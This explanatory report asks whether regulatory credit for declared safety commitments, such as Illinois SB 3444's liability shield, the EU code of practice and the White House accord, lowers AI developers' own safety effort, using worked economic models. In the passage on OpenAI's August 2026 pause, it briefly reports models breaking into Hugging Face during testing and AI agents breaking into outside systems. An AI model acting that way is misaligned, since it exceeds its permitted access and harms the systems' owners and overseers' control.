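# Does regulatory leniency for promised safety measures reduce AI developers' own safety effort?

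## What counts as credit, and what is a developer's own effort?

Regulatory leniency for promised safety measures means treating a company more gently because it has said it will take certain precautions. In artificial intelligence (AI), these companies are developers of large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They promise precautions such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring it while it runs and guarding it against theft. In return, a legislature may cap the developer's liability for harm its model causes, or a regulator may inspect the developer less often. Supporters expect these bargains to produce more safety work. Others suspect that the developer would have done the same work, or even more, without them.

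The order of events matters. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will employ 100 people on safety. In March, legislators, reassured by this, drop a bill that would have required outside inspections. Over the rest of the year, the developer decides how many people to hire and how much computing time to give them. The results of their work become known years later, and if they prevented an accident, that may never become known.

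The January announcement is a declared commitment, meaning a public or filed statement that the developer will take certain safety measures. The dropped bill is credit, meaning any easier treatment that a developer gets from a public authority or the law because of a declared commitment. The developer's own effort is the money, staff and computing power it then puts into safety, and the delay it accepts. The authority gives credit before the developer acts, so there is no effort to observe at that point.

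### Five kinds of credit

The kinds differ in when the developer benefits and in how easily an authority can change its mind.

| Kind of credit | What the authority does | When the developer benefits | Taking it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Clears a merger, joint project or model release that it would otherwise block | At once | Hard, once firms have merged or a model is in use |
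| Limited liability | Caps or bars claims for damages | When someone sues | Takes a new law, which may not reach past harm |
| Lighter inspection | Audits less often or asks for fewer documents | All the time | Fairly easy, if the authority learns of a reason |
| Smaller fines | Reduces the penalty for a violation | After a violation | Case by case |
| Rules not adopted | Drops or postpones a new rule | From that day on | Takes a fresh round of rule-making |

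Developers benefit from smaller fines and limited liability only after something has gone wrong, but these rules can affect their decisions beforehand because they know the rules when they set their budgets. If a law already provides that publishing a safety plan will halve any fine, the expected reduction can affect a developer's hiring this year.

Several of these can take the form of a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability or enforcement if it meets stated conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for instance, proposes one under competition law for joint safety research.

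### What credit can rest on

An authority can give credit for a promise, for a procedure that the developer has in place, or for a verified result.

Promises are the easiest to obtain. AI companies publish "if-then commitments", which are promises to apply a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described these as often vague, thinly justified and openly marked as preliminary, but defended them as a first version that a company can try out and improve, as it does with its products. That is a fair argument for writing commitments early but a weaker one for giving credit for them, because a company can rewrite its promise after receiving the credit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision among the main defects of AI laboratories' voluntary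 commitments so far.

Credit can be based on procedures, which outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour in which a company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The developer has to act before it benefits, but it would get the same credit if its audit department found little.

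Verified results are the scarcest basis for credit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found no established way to validate a developer's own decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the leading companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. A regulator who wanted to reward only verified results would therefore have little evidence to use at present.

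### Why developers spend on safety without credit

A developer would still spend something on safety with no credit on offer, and that amount is its baseline effort. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 illustrates some forms it can take. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company itself classes as critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold. It had also widened its automated monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves use when running. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026)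 that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks. OpenAI gave the break-in and the new model's abilities as its reasons and mentioned no favour from a regulator. Some of this may still not be baseline effort, since a company that expects lawmakers to be watching may spend partly to make a good impression on them.

Published commitments are a poor guide to a developer's own safety effort. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a governance framework matched to legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that its internal practices "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). If so, OpenAI could cut some of its safety effort without breaking any legal duty.

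Developers have a reason to spend on safety because customers can leave. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A developer also bears losses of its own when a model goes wrong after release. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The filing also says that Anthropic could face lawsuits over harm that its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and that a failure to manage safety risks could hurt the brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies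 going public routinely list every risk they can think of, so the filing is evidence that these motives exist, but not of how strong they are.

### How customers' costs reach the model provider

A developer can have a reason to invest in safety even if it bears no direct losses from accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains how, using a game-theoretic model in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider does not.

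The game has four steps. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety. Each agency bargains with it over the access fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the part of the cost that safety training cannot remove, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β sets how fast those costs shrink. N is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot, combining the agency's own data, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fit the agency's task less well.

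Each agency has a target for N, which can be called K:

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a data point and A measures how strongly the agency's profit reacts to its costs. The agency tops up whatever the provider supplied until it reaches K, and adds nothing if the provider has already got there. Costlier accidents raise b, and with it K.

A safer model saves each agency money, and bargaining gives the provider a share of that saving through the fee. The share is φ under a flat subscription and less under a fee per token (the unit of text by which providers often charge). But the provider pays the whole cost of its safety work, and pays it before bargaining starts. In Tsoy's equations, that spending cancels out of the negotiation because the provider has borne it whether or not any one agency signs.

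Suppose ten agencies have flat subscriptions, φ and ρ are both one half, data prices are equal for everyone and the target K is above 5. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider chooses n = (10 × ½ × ½)² = 6.25, while the level that maximises everyone's joint profit is (10 × ½)² = 25. Each agency then receives 2.5 units of useful safety data from the provider instead of 5, and buys the missing 2.5 itself. Together the agencies spend 25 units, while the provider saves only 18.75. The chatbots are exactly as safe as they would be at n = 25, but the total cost is higher. All the firms would gain if the agencies jointly paid the provider to do more, but each agency bargains alone.

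When the provider invests so much that the agencies add nothing, its investment alone determines how safe the chatbots are. Receiving only part of the gains lowers the provider's investment, while competition raises it because each agency values safety partly as a way of taking business from the others. With two agencies, an even split of the gains and moderately similar offers (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider invests less than would maximize joint profit. With ten agencies, it invests more than that, but still less than the level that is best for firms and consumers together. That level doesn't account for the harm that accidents do to consumers.

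Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law merely splits existing liability between the provider and agencies, investment does not change and the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment where training can reduce the accidents it covers, but may lower investment where training cannot, because it reduces the profits that pay for safety. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the credit is limited liability. A law that shields the provider and moves the same costs onto its business customers should leave safety unchanged, whereas a law that cancels those costs would usually reduce it.

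These results depend on the set-up. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that weak safety rules imposed only on the firms that adapt a model can reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and the lack of competing firms in their model. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and studies everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes.

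### Why the private level can be too low

Developers' private motives for preventing harm look weakest for catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to prevent harms that are thinly spread, delayed or hard to trace, and that a careful developer risks falling behind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a major AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because it could destroy public trust in the whole industry. Every developer benefits when one of them prevents such an accident, so each has reason to leave part of the expense to the others.

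Sources disagree about whether rivalry between developers reduces safety spending. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding more providers would lower their fees and leave safety investment unchanged. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats safety spending as "a cost that rivals can undercut", so that commitments erode. The two views are closer than they look, because safety in Tsoy's model costs money but takes no time, whereas a developer that pauses loses time to its rivals. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

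### Crowding out and crowding in

Suppose the developer that promised 100 safety staff hires all 100, but would have hired 130 without the credit, for its customers' sake and its own. It kept its promise, but the credit lowered its effort by 30 staff from the baseline, which is called crowding out. Suppose a second developer makes the same promise and hires only 90, but would have hired 70 without the credit. The credit raised its effort by 20 staff, which is called crowding in, even though it broke its promise.

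An inspector who counts the staff in December can tell which developer kept its word, but not which one the credit improved, because the 130 and the 70 are what the developers would have employed without the credit. Neither baseline is necessarily adequate. If the work required 200 people, the first developer would have been 70 short without the credit and is 100 short with it. The second, which the credit did improve, is still 110 short.

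## Which AI rules and proposals reward declared safety measures?

Several governments have offered, or considered offering, AI developers benefits in return for safety promises. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits over mass deaths, and under European Union (EU) law, regulators must consider a company's pledges when they set a fine. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 carries no formal reward. These arrangements differ in what the developer declares, what it gains, what evidence it must produce and what it loses if it breaks its promises.

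### A shield against catastrophe claims

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois Senate in February 2026, was the most generous of them. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". Frontier models are those that take more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

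A developer would have had to meet three conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it until the model's release. It must also have published a transparency report at release, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took in response.

Victims can usually sue a company for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is worse and harder to prove, because the company must have ignored a serious risk. For developers that met the three conditions, the bill would have removed negligence claims over the largest disasters but not smaller ones. Families could have sued such a developer for negligence if its model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 99 people and did little other damage, but not if the weapon killed 100.

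The conditions would not have been hard to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, risk thresholds and security practices. The developer would choose its own thresholds and outline the actions it "may take" on reaching them. It had to state whether it used outside assessors, but it could state that it used none, and it could redact trade secrets. A developer that promised little could easily keep its promise and get the same protection as one that promised a great deal.

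The condition that developers follow the protocol also ended at release. They had to describe how they would monitor deployed models, but they would have lost the shield for poor monitoring only if it was reckless.

A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for AI models. A developer would also count as compliant if it had an agreement with a federal agency that let the agency test its models and release information about the public ones, or if it complied with a similar framework in another state. California already requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it. If a court had found that law similar enough, a developer could have gained the Illinois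 shield with no safety work beyond what California required.

The bill set no fine for departing from a protocol and assigned nobody to check compliance before a lawsuit. A developer would have lost the shield only if a disaster happened, someone sued, and a court found that the developer had broken its protocol before release or acted recklessly.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic split over the bill

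In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, said that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

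Fernandez's phrase slightly overstates the bill, since its shield did not cover intentional or reckless conduct. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this exception would rarely help a victim, because intent is very hard to prove in cases involving AI. She added that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the publication duty "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection.

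OpenAI's argument holds only if the publication duty produces safety work that would not otherwise happen. That is doubtful for the leading companies, which were already publishing safety frameworks. The duty might have prompted more safety work at a developer that had published nothing, but that developer would have gained the same immunity as the others for a thin first protocol.

A month later OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. In written testimony for the company, Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report in the newsletter Transformer, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement. This explanation is hard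 to reconcile with the April statement, which praised the bill's approach and in which Munis recorded no reservations.

The industry group TechNet also wanted uniform rules. According to Cutinello, TechNet's Jarrett Catlin argued at a Senate hearing that separate state laws create a patchwork that smaller companies struggle to follow. This is a reason for a state to accept another authority's paperwork in place of its own, but not to cancel victims' claims. SB 3444 would have done both.

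The full Senate never voted on the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists four successive deadlines, the last on 22 May 2026, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee.

Illinois passed a different law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes it as the first US state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million, according to the Daily Herald. Most of it takes effect in January 2027.

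SB 315 doesn't reward developers for declaring safety measures. They must publish a framework and follow it, but doing so doesn't protect them from lawsuits. Like SB 3444, however, it lets developers write the standard by which others judge them. Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the law. Wisor told Capitol News Illinois that a company could promise to do A, B, C and D, and an evaluator could confirm that it had done them, but the model might still be too risky to release. Wisor nevertheless called the law "a huge step forward".

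### When a signature counts as compliance

The idea of accepting the EU code in place of state requirements is older than the Illinois bill. In August 2025, while California was considering its own safety law, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter asking the state to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

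Lehane's best argument was that a federal agency can draw on secret information and national security experts to test whether a model helps with weapons, while a state cannot. Testing could improve if credit led more developers to work with that agency. But Lehane asked for credit at the moment of signing, before anyone had examined anything. He also wrote that OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and that it had already committed to federal testing, so the state would have been rewarding OpenAI for decisions it had already made.

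The EU also rewards developers for signing a code of practice, but the reward is smaller. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out more specific measures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

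Until the EU adopts formal technical standards, companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies may face more requests for information. Signing therefore saves a company some trouble and uncertainty, but it does not release the company from any duty or affect lawsuits by people whom a model harms.

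Signing the code can also affect fines, which can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, and the Commission's guidelines mention them as a possible mitigating factor. The Act does not expressly make this conditional on the company having kept its commitments. The Commission could therefore reduce a fine for a company that signed the code and then ignored the relevant part of it. The Act does not require this reduction, and the Commission could also treat the broken commitment as a reason for a larger fine. How the possibility of a reduced fine affects developers' safety effort will depend on which approach the Commission usually takes.

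The European Commission has had little time to establish an enforcement practice, because under the EU AI Act's timetable it has been able to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026. In the year before that, it had promised patience with signatories that were still implementing the code of practice in good faith.

### Defences for following a recognised framework

Some US states give legal credit to developers that follow risk-management frameworks written by an outside body, so developers cannot set their own test. The clearest example is Texas, whose AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute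 of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI. Discovering the violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, can also support a defence. Without a defence, the company faces penalties of up to $200,000, sought by the state's attorney general, for each violation it cannot cure.

To use this defence, a company has to show that it had a working process and that the process found the problem. A promise alone is not enough. The defence covers a narrow range of conduct that has little to do with catastrophes, so it gives a frontier developer only a modest reason to change what it does.

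Colorado's original AI law contained a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed a recognised framework. The state has since repealed and replaced that law. The new version uses existing civil rights laws to judge bias (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). A company that had built its compliance programme around the original law had to reassess how much legal protection the programme would still provide.

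Credit that a state gives for safety measures also binds only that state. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they quietly alter a model's answers to satisfy state law. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* reports that the FTC emphasised that Congress put no safe harbour for state-law compliance into the federal statute. A developer could therefore do what a state rewards and still face a federal case.

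Federal legislation could displace state offers of leniency for safety measures. SB 3444 would have lapsed once Congress or a federal agency imposed overlapping requirements. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which became public in October 2026, would override some state laws. Relief from state rules would also be a form of leniency, given in exchange for whatever federal duties replaced them.

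### Approval for OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation in return for conditions on the company. A non-profit had controlled OpenAI since its early years. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money on ordinary terms. The attorneys general supervise charities in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, and they could have gone to court to stop the plan. Delaware set out its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California in a memorandum of understanding with the company.

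Several conditions concern safety. The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the non-profit's board can order precautions, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on that board. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

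These terms are easier to enforce than a published framework, because an attorney general can check who sits on a board and can sue. They specify who decides about safety but not how much the company spends on it. A committee with the power to stop a release may never use it, and an outsider could not easily tell whether that was because the models were safe enough. OpenAI had already created the committee in 2024, so this part of the conditions made an existing arrangement harder to abandon. That has some value even if it added no safety effort in 2025.

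The attorneys general gave most of their credit at once. They can still enforce the conditions, but undoing the new structure after investors have bought shares would be far harder than objecting beforehand.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement of 308 words. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Companies that train and release frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

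- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

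Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not require companies to publish their audits. It also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what an auditor should test. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the public has to rely on the company's account of the result.

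It is less clear what the signatories received in return. The accord's text offers them nothing, but on the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support "guardrails". That promise fits the kind of credit in which an authority holds back new rules. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the signatories as getting "grace from this government" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

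Yet Trump had opposed such rules long before the accord. He repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation. His government would probably have been lenient without the accord, so it is hard to say that it offered leniency in exchange for the promises. The accord may have mattered more in Congress, where opponents of legislation could cite it. It also allows for legislation, since the signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

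Sources differ on whether the companies promised anything new. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already operated all four layers and that the companies had spent September asking for stricter, binding oversight. Rugaber and colleagues wrote more cautiously that "some" of the actions were already under way or already promised. The companies' replies two weeks later support the cautious version. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators, and Meta pointed to work on its board's governance. Some of the companies evidently had not finished setting up external auditing, so full compliance would require some additional work. The replies do not show that the accord prompted any of this work, especially since Anthropic had been calling for outside evaluators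 before it signed.

Myers West also compared the accord with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. By that comparison the accord was vaguer, though neither had penalties.

### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that publishing voluntary commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. The agency would use its power against deceptive practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and the matter is important enough to affect that consumer.

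The accord seems to pass the first part of that test. It ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote publicly that the agreement should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Proving that such a claim was misleading would be much harder. The companies promised "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust. The agency could more easily pursue a company that falsely claimed an outside audit of its models than one whose audit was merely shallow. It would also need to show that the promise mattered to consumers, many of whom have never heard of it.

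Politics adds to the doubt. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A broken safety pledge would fall nearer to the second category. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the lunch before the signing and later joined Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", whose purpose is to keep the United States dominant in AI. According to AI Central, he has also publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, which suggests he is somewhat suspicious of their motives.

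Signing the accord did not give the companies immunity. A day later, the FTC announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms over risks to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems. AI Central reports that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and concerned how the companies disclosed and contained such incidents. If so, it was not a response to the accord.

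Another weakness of deception law as a way to protect safety effort is that it applies only to companies that make claims, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less or more vaguely. A new company that never signed the accord could not be accused of breaking it. A signatory that kept all its commitments under the accord but cut other safety work would not have deceived anyone either.

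### The terms side by side

| Bargain | What the developer declares | What it gains | Evidence required | What it loses by breaking the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled in May 2026) | A safety protocol and a transparency report, or an EU or federal commitment in their place | Immunity for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Published documents; if someone sues, proof that it followed the protocol up to release | The immunity, with no fine |
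| EU code of practice | That it will follow the code's measures | An easier way to show compliance, and possibly a smaller fine | Documents and answers to the Commission | The easier route; fines only for breaching the Act itself |
| Texas framework defence | Nothing in advance; it must actually follow a recognised framework | A defence against the state's claim | Substantial compliance, and a review that found the violation | The defence, leaving it open to fines |
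| OpenAI's restructuring terms | Non-profit control and a safety committee that can halt releases | No objection from the two attorneys general | Board membership and notice of governance changes | It can face a lawsuit, though the restructuring is hard to undo |
| White House accord | Four layers of control and audit | Nothing formal, from a government already opposed to new limits | An outside audit that it need not publish | No set penalty; possibly an FTC deception case |

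## How can credit for a promise lower a developer's effort?

Credit lowers a developer's effort if it removes some of the gain the developer expected from working on safety. A small model with invented numbers shows when that happens.

### A developer's choice in numbers

Call the developer's safety effort s, and suppose it costs s²/2. Effort then gets more expensive as the developer does more of it, and a developer that has already reached level s pays about s for each further unit. Each unit brings it 2 from customers and from avoided losses of its own, such as the expense of withdrawing a faulty model. Each unit also saves it 6 in damages that it would otherwise owe to other people. The return on its safety work is therefore

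2s + 6s − s²/2,

and it keeps adding effort as long as the next unit costs less than 8. It stops at s = 8.

Now suppose a legislature halves the developer's liability because the developer has promised to be careful. Each unit of effort then saves only 3 in damages, so the gain per unit falls to 5 and the developer stops at 5 units. The promise itself doesn't change this calculation, so even if the developer meant it, a sixth unit of safety work would cost more than it gains.

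If the legislature instead rewards the promise with a fixed payment R, the return is 8s + R − s²/2. The developer receives R whatever level of effort it chooses, so its effort stays at 8.

| Credit for the promise | Gain per unit of effort | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 |
| Fixed payment of any size | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 |
| Half of liability removed | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
| All liability removed | 2 | 2 |

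Halving liability is also an inefficient way to benefit a developer. Suppose a developer that did no safety work would cause harm of 60 to other people, and each unit of effort prevents 6 of it. Under full liability, the developer's effort is 8, and it pays for all of the remaining harm of 12. Under half liability, its effort falls to 5, harm of 30 remains, and the developer and the victims each bear 15. The developer comes out 10.5 ahead overall. A cash payment of 10.5 would have left it just as well off and kept its effort at 8.

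Credit crowds out effort when it weakens the consequences that were motivating that effort. The size of the credit alone does not have this effect, so a small cut in liability can do more harm than a very large reward. The model leaves out publicity and the threat of legislation, either of which can give a developer some reason to keep its promise.

### Sorting real credit by this test

Some liability relief works like the fixed payment. A developer has to pay lawyers to fight meritless claims however careful it has been, so a law that spared it only those costs would not change its safety effort. Cancelling well-founded claims as well would lower that effort.

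Dropping a rule can lower a developer's effort, even though it can also look like a fixed payment because it saves the developer money. If the rule would have required an effort of 10, the baseline is 10, and without the rule the developer goes back to 8.

The proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) falls between these cases. Developers that opt in to a scheme of private oversight would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when users misuse their models. They would remain liable under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights law, and for harm that does not arise from misuse. If misuse accounts for 4 of the 6 in the example, the gain per unit falls to 4 and effort falls too, unless the scheme's requirements prevent that. In a milder version, a court would assume that the developer took reasonable care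 until the victim proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). If that defeated a quarter of the misuse claims that would otherwise have succeeded, the gain per unit would fall only to 7.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that use AI systems. In the paper, each company decides how much to spend on checking its AI's output, and bears only a fraction of what failures cost society. The best outcome for society requires it to bear the full cost. Strict liability (which applies even to a careful company) and compulsory insurance raise the company's share, and credit in the form of limited liability lowers it. When the share reaches zero, the company stops checking. In the numerical example, however, effort never falls below 2, because customers and the developer's own losses still give it some reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance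 Work?* gives a reason to expect some effort to remain, since an accident hurts the company in ways that no payout makes good, whereas it is easier to be careless about harm to others.

### Evidence from industrial pollution

In 1998 the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution, without requiring them to promise anything in return. Some regional appeals courts had previously given parents less protection, so the ruling changed the position of only some parents. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the parents whose position changed with those whose position did not, before and after the decision.

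Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, relative to the others. The increase did not come from higher production. It appeared to come from lower investment in pollution-reducing equipment, which is close to what the model predicts for safety effort.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because factories already know how to cut emissions, and a drop in their spending soon shows up in the emissions figures. A cut in an AI developer's safety effort might not show up in any statistic for years. This makes the effect harder to detect among AI developers, but it is no reason to think the effect is smaller.

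### Relying on another firm's duty

A developer's safety effort can also fall even when its liability stays the same, because another firm has to do the work. AI products usually pass through several firms. One might train a general model, and another might adapt it to summarise doctors' notes and sell the result. A regulator that trusts the first firm's promises may leave it alone and put the binding duties on the second.

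*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, under which a party that can reduce a harm but bears none of its cost tends to invest too little in preventing it. Its example is a human supervisor who approves the last step of an automated process. The supervisor can be held liable for an error caused by a memory component, while the component's designer faces no liability.

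Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari went further in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and showed that a duty on the second firm alone can leave the finished product less safe than no duty at all. Their game has a model provider and a specialist that adapts the model for one field. It runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the specialist or both.
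2. The provider brings the model up to some level of safety.
3. The specialist raises it further, or drops out, in which case neither firm earns anything.
4. The product brings in revenue, which the two firms share.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and revenue equals the product's final safety level. Each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue evenly, each earns half a unit for every unit of safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of about 0.19.

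Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, which is less than the product already achieves. The provider moves first, so it can work out how the specialist would respond if it invested nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would start from zero and stop at 0.25, and the provider would earn little. With the rule, the specialist must go from zero to 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because its half of the revenue is 0.245 and reaching 0.49 costs 0.24, which leaves a profit of about 0.005. The provider collects 0.245 and spends nothing, so it earns more than it did before the rule. It therefore cuts its investment from 0.25 to zero, and the product falls to 0.49.

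The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small only because of the duty chosen for the example. Under the paper's formulas, any duty between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, and a duty of 0.38 would make the product about a quarter less safe than no duty would. A duty below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider would rather keep its share of a product with safety of 0.5.

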